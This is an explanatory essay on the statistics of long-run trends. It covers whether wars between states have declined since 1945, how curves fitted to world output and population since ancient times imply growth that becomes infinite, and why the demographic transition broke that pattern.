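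Deaths per person is a good measure of the risk to an ordinary person, but a worse measure of how inclined states are to fight. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, points out that dividing by world population assumes that a larger population in Canada would mean more violence in a war in Yemen. Because world population has grown so much, dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars have stayed the same.

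Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states causes the same problem. If the number of states rose from 50 to 200, the number of pairs would rise from 1,225 to 19,900, and wars per pair would fall by 94% even if the number of wars stayed the same.

The start date matters just as much. Clauset counts a war between states as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of his data. His figures give these rates:

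| Period in which the wars began | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | about 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | about 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The rate fell by almost 80% compared with the period from 1914 to 1939, but by only about 20% compared with the century before 1914. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb argues that the drop after 1945 is an illusion of the kind that naturally follows an enormous event, especially one chosen for its size.

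### When a few events dominate

War sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning the largest wars are so much larger than a typical one that they dominate the total. The median war in Clauset's data killed about 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

Clauset illustrates how strange such data are by imagining that Americans' heights followed a similar distribution with today's average. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone who passed these people in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out.

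Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The curve that best fitted the large ones had such a heavy tail that its average was infinite. Since no war can kill more people than exist, they capped casualties at the world's population and recalculated the average. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the corrected average was about twice the average in the historical data. So even a long record of past wars probably understates how deadly war is, because it is likely to contain too few of the worst ones.

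They also found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths had come 93 years apart on average, with wide variation. Several decades without one are therefore only weak evidence that such conflicts have become rarer. In the abstract they present their results as at odds with the long peace, but in the body they conclude that the data support neither a structural change nor the absence of one. The conclusion in the body is better, because a change could easily go unnoticed when the events are this rare.

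Old records also contain biases that work in opposite directions. Historians have lost track of many small ancient wars, so the number of wars appears to rise over time. They group some old wars under a single name, such as "the Mongol invasions", which makes past wars look larger than they were.

### Clauset's test

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether the long peace would be surprising if nothing about war had changed. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and compared the real history with simulated ones. The simplest version works like this:

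1. Keep the year in which each war actually began.
2. Give each war a new size, drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. The same size can come up more than once.
3. Count how many large wars occur over time.
4. Repeat this many times and see how often a period as quiet as 1940–2003 appears.

Nothing changes in 1945 in these simulations, yet about 62% of them contain a period at least as long and as quiet as the real one after 1945. About 11% contain a period as violent as 1914–1939.

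The 62% figure allows the quiet period to fall anywhere in the record. For someone who had a reason to expect a change around 1940 before seeing the data, the relevant probability is the one for those 64 years in particular. At the average rate for the whole period, 24 large wars in 181 years, we would expect roughly 8.5 in 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15%. The long peace is therefore more unusual than it looks from the 62% figure, though still not very surprising.

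Clauset then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars continued at the slower post-war rate, it would take about 100 years after 2003 to be confident that something had changed. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. He gave a range of 100 to 140 years in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*. He claims to have ruled out only a dramatic change, and he accepts that there is good evidence that alliances, trade and democracy make wars less likely.

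Clauset's model can't be extended indefinitely. It predicts a war with a billion battle deaths after a median wait of 1,339 years. Clauset takes the absence of any such war as a sign that the rules of conflict were different in the more distant past, but this absence is weak evidence because the world's population only reached a billion around 1800.

### How long must a quiet period last?

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. According to the Mershon Center, he found about two systemic wars per century over the past five centuries, or a 2% chance in any year. At that rate, he argued, the world would need about 150 years without a systemic war before anyone could establish a trend towards peace.

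If the chance of an event is p each year, and each year is independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, the chance of 70 quiet years is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%. The chance of 150 quiet years is just under the 5% threshold that statisticians usually use for calling a result surprising. A quiet period generally has to last about three times the average gap between events to reach that threshold.

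The years from 1945 to 2026 give these results for several kinds of event:

| Event | Average gap | Chance of 81 quiet years if nothing has changed | Quiet years needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented event, for comparison | 10 years | 0.02% | 29 |
| Systemic war (Braumoeller) | 50 years | 19% | 149 |
| Conflict with at least 5 million deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 93 years | 42% | 278 |
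| War with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (Clauset) | 161 years | 60% | 481 |

The rarer an event is, the longer we have to wait to learn whether it has become even rarer. Heavy tails make this worse, because the events that contribute most to the total are also the rarest.

A real improvement could also go unconfirmed. Suppose that the yearly chance of systemic war fell from 2% to 1% in 1945. Confirming the drop would take 149 years without such a war, and the chance of going that long without one would still be only 22%. Most likely another war would come first, and people would conclude that nothing had changed.

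But 81 quiet years are still some evidence. The chance of a run that long is 44% if the risk is 1% a year and 19% if it is 2%. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should now be about 69% confident in the lower one. That is far from proof, but it might be enough to affect a decision.

A forecaster can get an answer sooner by tracking something more frequent than large wars, such as border clashes. This works only if small clashes and large wars have the same causes.

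### Replies and newer tests

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied to Taleb that his own book already contained 21 pages on the danger of reading trends into the history of war and another dozen on war's heavy tails. Spagat, an economist who has written with Pinker on the subject, adds that much of the book would still hold even if its claim about war were wrong, because it covers many other kinds of violence.

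Pinker and Spagat also objected that concluding that war hasn't changed requires directly comparing the periods before and after the supposed change. Fagan and colleagues report that Spagat and Stijn van Weezel later did this, and found a change for some definitions of a large war but not for others. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) found no evidence that war had declined or got worse when he used absolute war sizes.

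Fagan and colleagues used a method that searches for any number of changes without a date chosen in advance, after trying it on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They found likely changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994. This is the best statistical support for the view that something changed after the Second World War. But with changes at both 1910 and 1950, the world wars look more like an unusually violent interruption than part of a steady decline over centuries. The method used the order of the wars but ignored the time between them, so it tested whether the sizes of wars had changed, not how often they occurred.

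*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) still describes claims of a lasting decline in war as controversial. It examines how the number of deaths changed from year to year within conflicts between 1946 and 2008. In most cases, fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier in the next year as to become less deadly by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, but wars between states did not. So even during the long peace, a war between states that began small could have become enormous. This helps explain the heavy tail, and makes it less reassuring that most recent wars stayed small.

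*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to make up for the shortage of large wars by adding a different kind of data. Starting from an earlier estimate that war changed in 1950, it combines the battle deaths with how often the word "anti-war" appeared in books each year from 1823 to 2003. The extra data can make the date more precise only if changes in war and in the use of the word have the same underlying cause, which the paper assumes. But people might also write "anti-war" more often because of one unpopular war, or because the word became fashionable.

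### Picking the measure after seeing the result

Different measures of war lead to different conclusions, even within one researcher's work. Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) is largely a criticism of Pinker, and Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes one of its results. The table lists that result alongside results from the Mershon Center's account of Braumoeller's work.

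| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| War deaths per person | Falling |
| Uses of force by states | Fairly level until the First World War, then rising |
| Uses of force per pair of states with a reason to fight | No clear change in 200 years |
| Rate at which states start conflicts | Quadrupled from 1815 to the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half |

Someone who wanted to show that war was declining, rising or staying the same could find support here. These results could all be true, because they answer different questions. It is a mistake to choose the question after seeing which answer it gives.

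Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose nothing about war has changed, and a researcher tries ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a change by accident. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. Real measures of war overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but trying several start dates and units would raise it again. Fagan and colleagues warn that some researchers have searched for dates of change to support a theory they already held.

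The usual protection is to fix the measure, unit and start date before looking at the data. This is difficult for the history of war or technology, because everyone who studies it already knows roughly what happened. A forecaster can still choose the measure by asking what the conclusion is about. Deaths per person suit a claim about how safe people are, and the frequency of large wars suits a claim about whether civilisation will survive. The forecaster can also publish results for other reasonable measures, including those that show the opposite trend.

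## Fitting a curve to long-run growth

After choosing gross world product (GWP) as the measure and 10,000 BCE as the start date, a forecaster then fits a curve to the figures. Several curves fit the same history closely but give very different projections. World output grows about ninefold by 2100 on some and reaches infinity before 2050 on others.

### Where the ancient figures come from

The ancient GWP figures are estimates of population multiplied by estimates of income per person. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) used the subsistence income of $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier. From the year 1 onwards, he relied on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which cover only a handful of dates before 1820.

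To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. That assumption probably gives the wrong direction for at least one period. In his series, income per person drops from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, but historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, GWP in the series rises about 460-fold. Population grows 260-fold, while income per person less than doubles. A curve fitted to GWP before the nineteenth century therefore mostly describes population growth.

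The population figures are rough too. Most of the early ones come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Scholars estimate early populations from evidence such as ancient censuses and the number of people a given kind of farming could feed. Roodman notes that published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but authors have copied and adjusted each other's numbers, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A database made for climate modelling lists uncertainty ranges of plus or minus 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Roodman used those ranges to give the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

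Population estimates for dates before 10,000 BCE are close to guesswork. One published source gives about half a million people for a period more than 500,000 years ago, but Roodman multiplied the area and population density stated in the same source and got 9.65 million.

Researchers also disagree about growth in recent centuries. The economist Brad De Long, who made an earlier GWP series, added a factor of four to growth between 1800 and 2000 because ordinary statistics miss much of the improvement in the quality and variety of goods. Roodman left out this adjustment because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and he had no way to measure by how much.

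### Roodman's model

Roodman's full model adds two terms to his basic equation, in which the growth rate depends on GWP (y) and the constants s and B:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ allows for gradual decay, as when buildings fall down or people forget skills. He estimates that δ is close to zero. The random shock stands for plagues, wars, lucky inventions and everything else the equation leaves out.

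Each simulated history starts with an economy of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. At each small time step, the computer calculates the growth rate for the economy's current size, adds a random shock and updates the size. An economy that gets ahead early through luck grows faster from then on because it is larger. Of 20 simulated histories that Roodman plotted, one takes off by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE.

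The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories. The fit is good, but the test is less demanding than it sounds because the simulated histories are so spread out. The data are clearly inconsistent with growth at a constant average rate, which is a stronger result.

Roodman hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible. It didn't. Starting from GWP in 2019, the fitted model makes it almost certain, with a median date of 2047. The date changes somewhat with the data used, as Roodman's own checks show:

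| Data fitted | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (his preferred version) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred version, with the oldest figures divided by about 2.7 and later ones by less | 0.49 | 2050 |
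| Preferred version, with the oldest figures multiplied by about 2.7 and later ones by less | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World population instead of GWP | 0.56 | 2175 |

Large errors in the ancient figures hardly change the projected date if they are all in the same direction. But fitting the curve to population instead of output shifts the date by more than a century, because population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

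The version that starts a million years ago gives a 98% chance that output never takes off, which would make human civilisation a fluke. Roodman offers two explanations. The model might be roughly right, and only people in a history that took off are around to fit curves to it. Or it might leave out too much, such as population growth keeping incomes near subsistence and the effect of language on how fast ideas spread. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE partly to avoid the second problem.

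### How long until infinity

The date of infinite output follows from two numbers, B and the current growth rate. Leave out the shocks and the decay, and call the growth rate g:

1. By the equation, g is proportional to y^B.
2. If y grows by a small percentage, y^B grows by B times that percentage. Since y grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate B × g.
3. It follows that 1/g falls by B every year.
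4. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, so

years to infinity = 1 ÷ (B × g)

At 3% growth, 1/g is about 33.3. If B is 0.55, 1/g falls by 0.55 a year and reaches zero after about 61 years. The table gives the result for four values of B and shows what would happen in the first 30 years.

| B | Years to infinity from 3% growth | Growth rate after 30 years | Output after 30 years, as a multiple of today's |
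|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 30% | 10 |
| 0.55 | 61 | 5.9% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 333 | 3.3% | 2.6 |
| 0 | never | 3% | 2.5 |

After 30 years, the bottom two rows differ by less than ordinary economic ups and downs. Data from a whole career might therefore not show whether B is 0.1 or 0, even though the curve reaches infinity only if B is 0.1.

On this formula, 3% growth in 2019 and a B of 0.55 give a date of about 2080. Roodman's median date is 33 years earlier because his model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy instead of using the actual rate. For an economy of $73.6 trillion, his fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the 2.9% in his data for 2019. At 7%, the economy would reach infinite size in about 25 years, in 2044, and the model's random shocks move the median to 2047.

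The model treats slow recent growth as bad luck that will end immediately. If the slowdown lasts, the same value of B gives a date several decades later, and B may also have fallen.

### Where the model was surprised

Roodman tested how well the model would have predicted the past. To test 1820, for example, he fitted it only to figures up to 1700, simulated many paths forward, and checked where the real 1820 figure fell among them. It was at the 95th percentile, so growth had been much faster than the model predicted. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surprises. Since 1990, four figures in a row have fallen low in the simulated range.

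If the model were right, the 14 dates Roodman tested would fall evenly and independently across the percentiles, and the chance of three particular dates all landing above the 90th would be one in a thousand. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model can't fully account for an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

Roodman also checked how more recent data changed the forecast. Moving the end of the data from 2000 to 2019 delayed the median date of infinite output by 16 years, from 2031 to 2047.

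The gap has probably widened since. On his fitted line, GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take growth of about 11% a year from 2019. The IMF expects growth of 3.1% in 2026. If growth has averaged that much since 2019, which is slightly generous given the 2020 recession, GWP is now about $91 trillion, compared with about $130 trillion on the line. To meet the line in 2037, the world economy would have to grow by nearly 17% a year from now.

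The time-to-infinity formula gives a simpler test. If history had followed a smooth hyperbolic curve with B at 0.55, every period would point to the same date. These are the dates that follow from the growth rates in Roodman's series, counting from the middle of each period:

| Period | Growth of GWP per year | Implied year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | about 2110 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | about 2061 |
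| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | about 1979 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | about 2034 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | about 1999 |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | about 2045 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | about 2059 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | about 2085 |

Someone who did this calculation in 1973 would have expected infinite output around the end of the century. Random shocks explain some of the scatter, but the growth rate has also not risen for half a century, even though the economy more than quadrupled. With B at 0.55, a fourfold increase in size should have roughly doubled the growth rate.

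### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's growth modes explain the same history without any smooth acceleration, because a faster mode occasionally overtakes a slower one.

An invented example shows how the combined output of two sectors, each growing at a constant rate, can look like a revolution. Suppose a farming sector starts with an output of 1,000 and doubles every 900 years, while a new sector starts with an output of 1 and doubles every 15 years. After 75 years, total output has risen by only 9%. After 150 years it has more than doubled, and after 225 years it is 34 times its original size.

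Hanson fitted two versions of this idea to a history of world output going back two million years, in a draft of May 2000. The first simply adds four exponential curves together. The second uses three, and combines them with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch between modes more sudden, and a value close to 0 makes it very slow. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. He estimated it at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, perhaps because each made the other more productive.

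| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four curves | Began to dominate | Doubling time, CES version | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years after 550 million BCE.

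Both versions fit closely, with average errors below 2%. Hanson's best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004, four years after he wrote. But the growth modes had an advantage in this comparison, because each version has eight numbers that he could adjust to match the data, while a hyperbolic curve has two or three. Hanson also says the unnamed mode seems to be there only because a simple sum can't otherwise produce a slow enough industrial revolution.

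The CES version also overestimates present growth. In 2020, when the old and new modes are supposed to contribute equally, its growth rate is the average of theirs, or about 5.5% a year. Part of the gap between that and actual growth comes from the data, since Hanson used De Long's preferred figures, which are adjusted for better goods. Output in those figures rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. In Roodman's series it rose 13-fold from 1913 to 2000, which suggests about 17-fold for the whole century. But De Long's adjustment adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year, which isn't enough to close the gap.

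### Projecting the next mode

To estimate when another mode might arrive, Hanson assumed that future transitions will resemble past ones in two ways. First, each mode should last for about as many doublings of world output as an earlier one did. In the CES version, hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. Second, the doubling time should shrink by about as much as it did in past transitions. It fell by a factor of roughly 150 from brain growth to hunting, 250 from hunting to farming and 145 from farming to industry.

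Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the precision depends on the choice of model. With the sum of four curves, the same method gives anything from about 18 days to four years, because the last two transitions were much smaller. Also, one of the three factors compares the size of animals' brains with the output of an economy.

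His dates are more scattered:

| Version and assumption | Candidate dates for the next mode |
|---|---|
| Sum of four curves, same number of output doublings as an earlier mode | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 |
| CES version, same number of output doublings as an earlier mode | 1976, 1996, 2072 |
| CES version, counting only the doublings of the dominant mode's own output | 2067, 2075, 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when he wrote. He noted that industry had by then produced more doublings than hunting or farming, even though in the CES version the industrial mode hadn't fully arrived. The earliest of the other seven dates is 2032, so the record since 2000 hasn't tested them.

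Hanson tested the method by fitting both versions to data up to 1900. The sum of four curves predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in his data. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted a 22-fold rise. It got the doubling time for industry almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

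This is an impressive result for a forecast over a century, but the forecast was easier than the one he wants to make. By 1900 industrial growth was well under way, and the model only had to extend it. A test comparable to predicting the next mode would be to fit the model to data up to 1600 and see whether it predicts the rise of industry.

The projection also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) wrote that a faster growth mode might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 draft gave a doubling time of weeks and stated that the world economy "will likely see" such a change within a century. Hanson (2000) then reworked the paper to ask whether the high US stock prices of the time could be rational. In the later abstract, he gave a doubling time in days but wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests"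 it. In a still later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected that sometime in the next century or so the economy would take no more than five years to switch to doubling every month or faster.

The cautious wording is better because two past transitions between economic modes can show that such changes happen, but they provide very little evidence about how regular the changes are.

### Did growth speed up before the Industrial Revolution?

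Roodman's curve requires growth to have sped up throughout history, while Hanson's requires a roughly constant growth rate within each mode. Data from the long period between the first farms and the first factories should show which is right.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. He found very little support for it. He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thought a single transition explained this at least as well as a long-standing trend did. The early data were mostly too unreliable to decide the matter. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph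 in an older book.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the loss of these data mattered less than Garfinkel thought, but he accepted that figures for the year 1 were too noisy to show acceleration. A small calculation with the population figures in Roodman's series shows why. The series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500. Changing only the middle number gives:

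| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 million (1.5 times lower) | 2,080 years | 760 years | speeds up a lot |
| 168 million (as in the series) | 1,850 years | 1,080 years | speeds up |
| 252 million (1.5 times higher) | 1,670 years | 1,880 years | slows down slightly |

All three numbers are within the 75% margin of error for that date. This is consistent with Roodman's finding that errors in the ancient data hardly affect his results. He moved all the old figures up or down together, whereas here only one moves. An error in a single figure can make an acceleration in the farming era appear or disappear, but it has little effect on a date that depends mostly on the last few centuries.

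Garfinkel also looked at population estimates based on counts of radiocarbon-dated remains. These estimates often show bursts of rapid growth in different regions, which he thought fitted the idea of separate transitions. Christiano doubted that the method works when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He added that a steadily accelerating process with random disturbances also produces bursts, and that anyone can fit two exponential curves to a burst afterwards.

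He also thought that Garfinkel's alternative had an unfair advantage, because three exponential curves have many more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve and so should fit better even if they are wrong. Even so, they fit the data after 1500 badly, and those are the most reliable data available. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of exponential curves, and that crops brought from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, gave population a one-time boost after 1500.

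### Roodman's reply

Roodman joined the discussion and mostly agreed with Christiano. He first objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Growth in proportion to size means that B is 1, but any B above 0 leads to infinity, so showing that B isn't 1 doesn't refute most of the hypothesis. Garfinkel accepted this objection as "completely valid".

It matters which version people test. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth rates in De Long's data as rising roughly linearly with the size of the economy, which would put B near 1. Roodman got 0.52 when he fitted his model to De Long's data since 10,000 BCE. Starting from 3% growth, the modelled economy would reach infinity in 33 years if B is 1 and in 64 years if B is 0.52.

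The ancient data don't clearly show that B is above 0, either. When Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population before 1700, his range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, which is ordinary exponential growth, as well as values that lead to infinity within a lifetime at today's growth rate. Christiano objected that the method relies on noisy changes over short periods instead of comparing dates far apart. But a better method can't help much if the population figure for a key date could be wrong by half.

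Roodman's second objection was that Garfinkel, Hanson and nearly everyone else in the field, with Kremer as the main exception, had judged their curves without testing the errors. Any curve will "fit" any history if the researcher puts all the differences down to error. To test a curve, the researcher has to state in advance what the errors should look like. Usually they should be independent, so that one figure being above the curve does not change the chance that the next one will be. Suppose someone fits an S-shaped curve to population, and it levels off in 1950 while the real population keeps rising. Every error after 1950 will then be in the same direction, which shows that the curve has the wrong shape.

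This is a fair criticism, and Roodman's own model fails the test. The technical paper reports that the model's errors are not independent. They ran high in the nineteenth century and have run low since. If the errors in the preferred version were independent, the chance of a pattern this strong would be less than 1%. His model is still easier to learn from than a curve without a stated error term, because we can see where it goes wrong.

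Third, he conceded that it was quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are behind us. He had started with the smooth model partly to see whether the Industrial Revolution could be random noise around a steady trend, and he found that it could not. But he thought the episodic view lacked a theory, because nobody had written down a simple equation in which the state of the economy leads to occasional jumps in its growth rate. He also argued that the episodic view can still lead to strange conclusions. If a new growth mode with a doubling time of days is followed by another that is faster by the same factor, output still heads towards infinity, in a series of steps.

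Karnofsky makes a similar point in *A note on historical economic growth*. He had used Roodman's curve to argue that growth might accelerate enormously this century. He thinks that if the curve is wrong, his argument is weaker but survives, because Hanson's growth modes also lead to a dramatic acceleration within a century or so. He admits there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. His reply answers a critic who accepts Hanson's pattern, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel, who thinks there may have been one great transition and that it doesn't tell us whether there will be another.

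### What holds under every curve

Here is what several of the curves imply for world output in 2100. All the rows with a stated growth rate start from 2026.

| Curve | World output in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2.5% a year | 6 times today's |
| Steady growth of 3% a year | 9 times today's |
| B of 0.1, starting from 3% | 12 times today's |
| B of 0.55, starting from 3% | infinite from about 2087 |
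| Roodman's fitted model | infinite from about 2047 |
| Hanson's next mode, if it arrives by then | limited only by how fast growth can physically go |

The 2.5% figure is the top of the range Roodman gives for a conventional forecast, which is based on population growth slowing and poor countries finishing their catch-up with rich ones.

Whichever curve is right, today's rate of growth is historically recent, and no error in the ancient data could change this. If output had always grown by 3% a year, world output in the tenth century would have been less than one dollar. Growth must therefore have sped up a great deal, whether smoothly, in several jumps or in one. So nobody can defend a forecast of 3% growth for the next thousand years by saying that growth has always been that fast.

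All of the curves also put output in 2100 above today's level, as would an S-shaped curve that levels off somewhere above the present. This supports only the claim that output will rise if nothing interrupts it. Roodman's work gives a reason to take that condition seriously. When he added natural resources, which economic activity depletes, to a more detailed version of the model, output still shot upwards, but resources then ran down and output fell to almost nothing. He reads this simulation and the infinities in the simpler model as signs that an economy whose growth feeds on itself is unstable and could grow or shrink sharply, though he doesn't treat the simulation as a forecast.

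The curves give different predictions about whether growth will speed up again, and their fit to past data can't show which is right. The ancient figures are too uncertain, and the 50 years without acceleration in the recent figures could be either a pause or the end of the trend.

A probability-weighted average of the curves' forecasts would be useless here. Suppose someone gives steady 3% growth a 95% chance and Roodman's model 5% (an invented split). Their average forecast for 2100 is infinite, because 5% of infinity is still infinity. Roodman made this point himself, as a reason to take extreme outcomes more seriously. A better summary of those beliefs is probably that output will most likely be about nine times today's level, which is also the median forecast, with a 5% chance of something far outside previous experience.

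## What drives the trend, and whether AI would restart it

The historical figures can't show whether growth will speed up again, because several curves fit them about equally well. A forecaster also has to know what made growth speed up in the past and whether that cause still operates. A 1960 population forecast shows how badly a well-fitted curve can mislead a forecaster who gets part of the cause wrong.

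### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted a curve that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke, since, as Yakovenko explains, it is von Foerster's birthday. Their formula for the population in year t is:

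population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. The formula also implies that the growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the years left. The table compares the formula's results with rounded modern population estimates.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate the formula implies |
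|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

The formula stayed within about 12% of the true total for forty years, which is better than most forecasts, but then it failed. It gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, while Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) puts the population in July of that year at about 8.3 billion.

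The growth rate showed much earlier than the total population did that the forecast was failing. World population has never grown faster than 2.1% a year, the rate it reached in 1968, and from about 1980 the formula required faster growth than that. The forecast still seemed to be doing well in 1990 to anyone who checked only the total.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that their method was becoming more reliable over time. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date when population would become infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also pointed out that they were extending two thousand years of data by only 4% in time, though over that period their projection took the population from under 3 billion to infinity.

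The paper had a serious purpose. In the usual model of population growth, crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that creatures able to communicate can cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming hazards and grows faster. They thought people would therefore always find ways to feed themselves, and would eventually run out of room instead of food. To prevent this, they wanted a control mechanism, called a "peoplo-stat", to cut the average family to just over two children.

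Families have since come close to that size without any worldwide control mechanism. According to Kurier, the average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2. The 1960 forecast therefore did have a mechanism behind it, part of which may have been right, but it wrongly assumed that people who could support more children would keep having them.

### More people, more ideas

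The economist Michael Kremer gave the mechanism a more precise form in 1993. His explanation of why growth sped up is a loop:

1. A larger population contains more people who might think of something useful.
2. Everyone can use a good idea at once. Two farmers can't use the same plough at the same time, but any number can copy its design.
3. Better methods produce more food.
4. More food allows more children to survive, until the typical person is back near subsistence.
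5. The larger population then has still more ideas.

Suppose, using invented figures, that every million people think of enough improvements to raise food production by 0.01% a year, and that population grows as fast as food production. A population of ten million would then grow by 0.1% a year, and one of twenty million by 0.2%. This produces the 1960 curve again, this time from claims that can each be checked.

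Kremer tested the loop in two ways. He compared the population's growth rate with its size over a very long period, the test Garfinkel criticised because the ancient figures are poor. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If people are the source of ideas, regions that started with more people should have ended up with better technology.

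Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says the five regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The test needs only a rough ranking of the early populations, so errors in the ancient data affect it little. But the regions also differed in other ways. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might by itself explain why Australians did not take up farming earlier.

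### How the loop broke

The fourth step stopped working in the richer countries around 1880. Since then, families there have had fewer children as incomes have risen, a change demographers call the demographic transition. As a result, more output now makes people richer instead of increasing the population.

Economists explain the change in several ways. In one model that Davidson describes, parents choose smaller families once they are rich enough. In another, the pace of technological change lowers the birth rate. Davidson calls an input to growth "accumulable" if producing more output increases its supply. Either way, human labour is no longer accumulable, though machines and technology still are.

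If the loop caused growth to accelerate, breaking it should have stopped the acceleration, and this is roughly what happened. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. The growth rate of world output kept rising until the third quarter of the twentieth century, plausibly because poorer countries went through the transition later and were also catching up with richer ones.

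Anyone can defend a failed curve by saying that it applied only until it failed. The demographic transition is a better defense than most because birth records show that it happened, and those records are independent of the output figures that the curve failed to predict.

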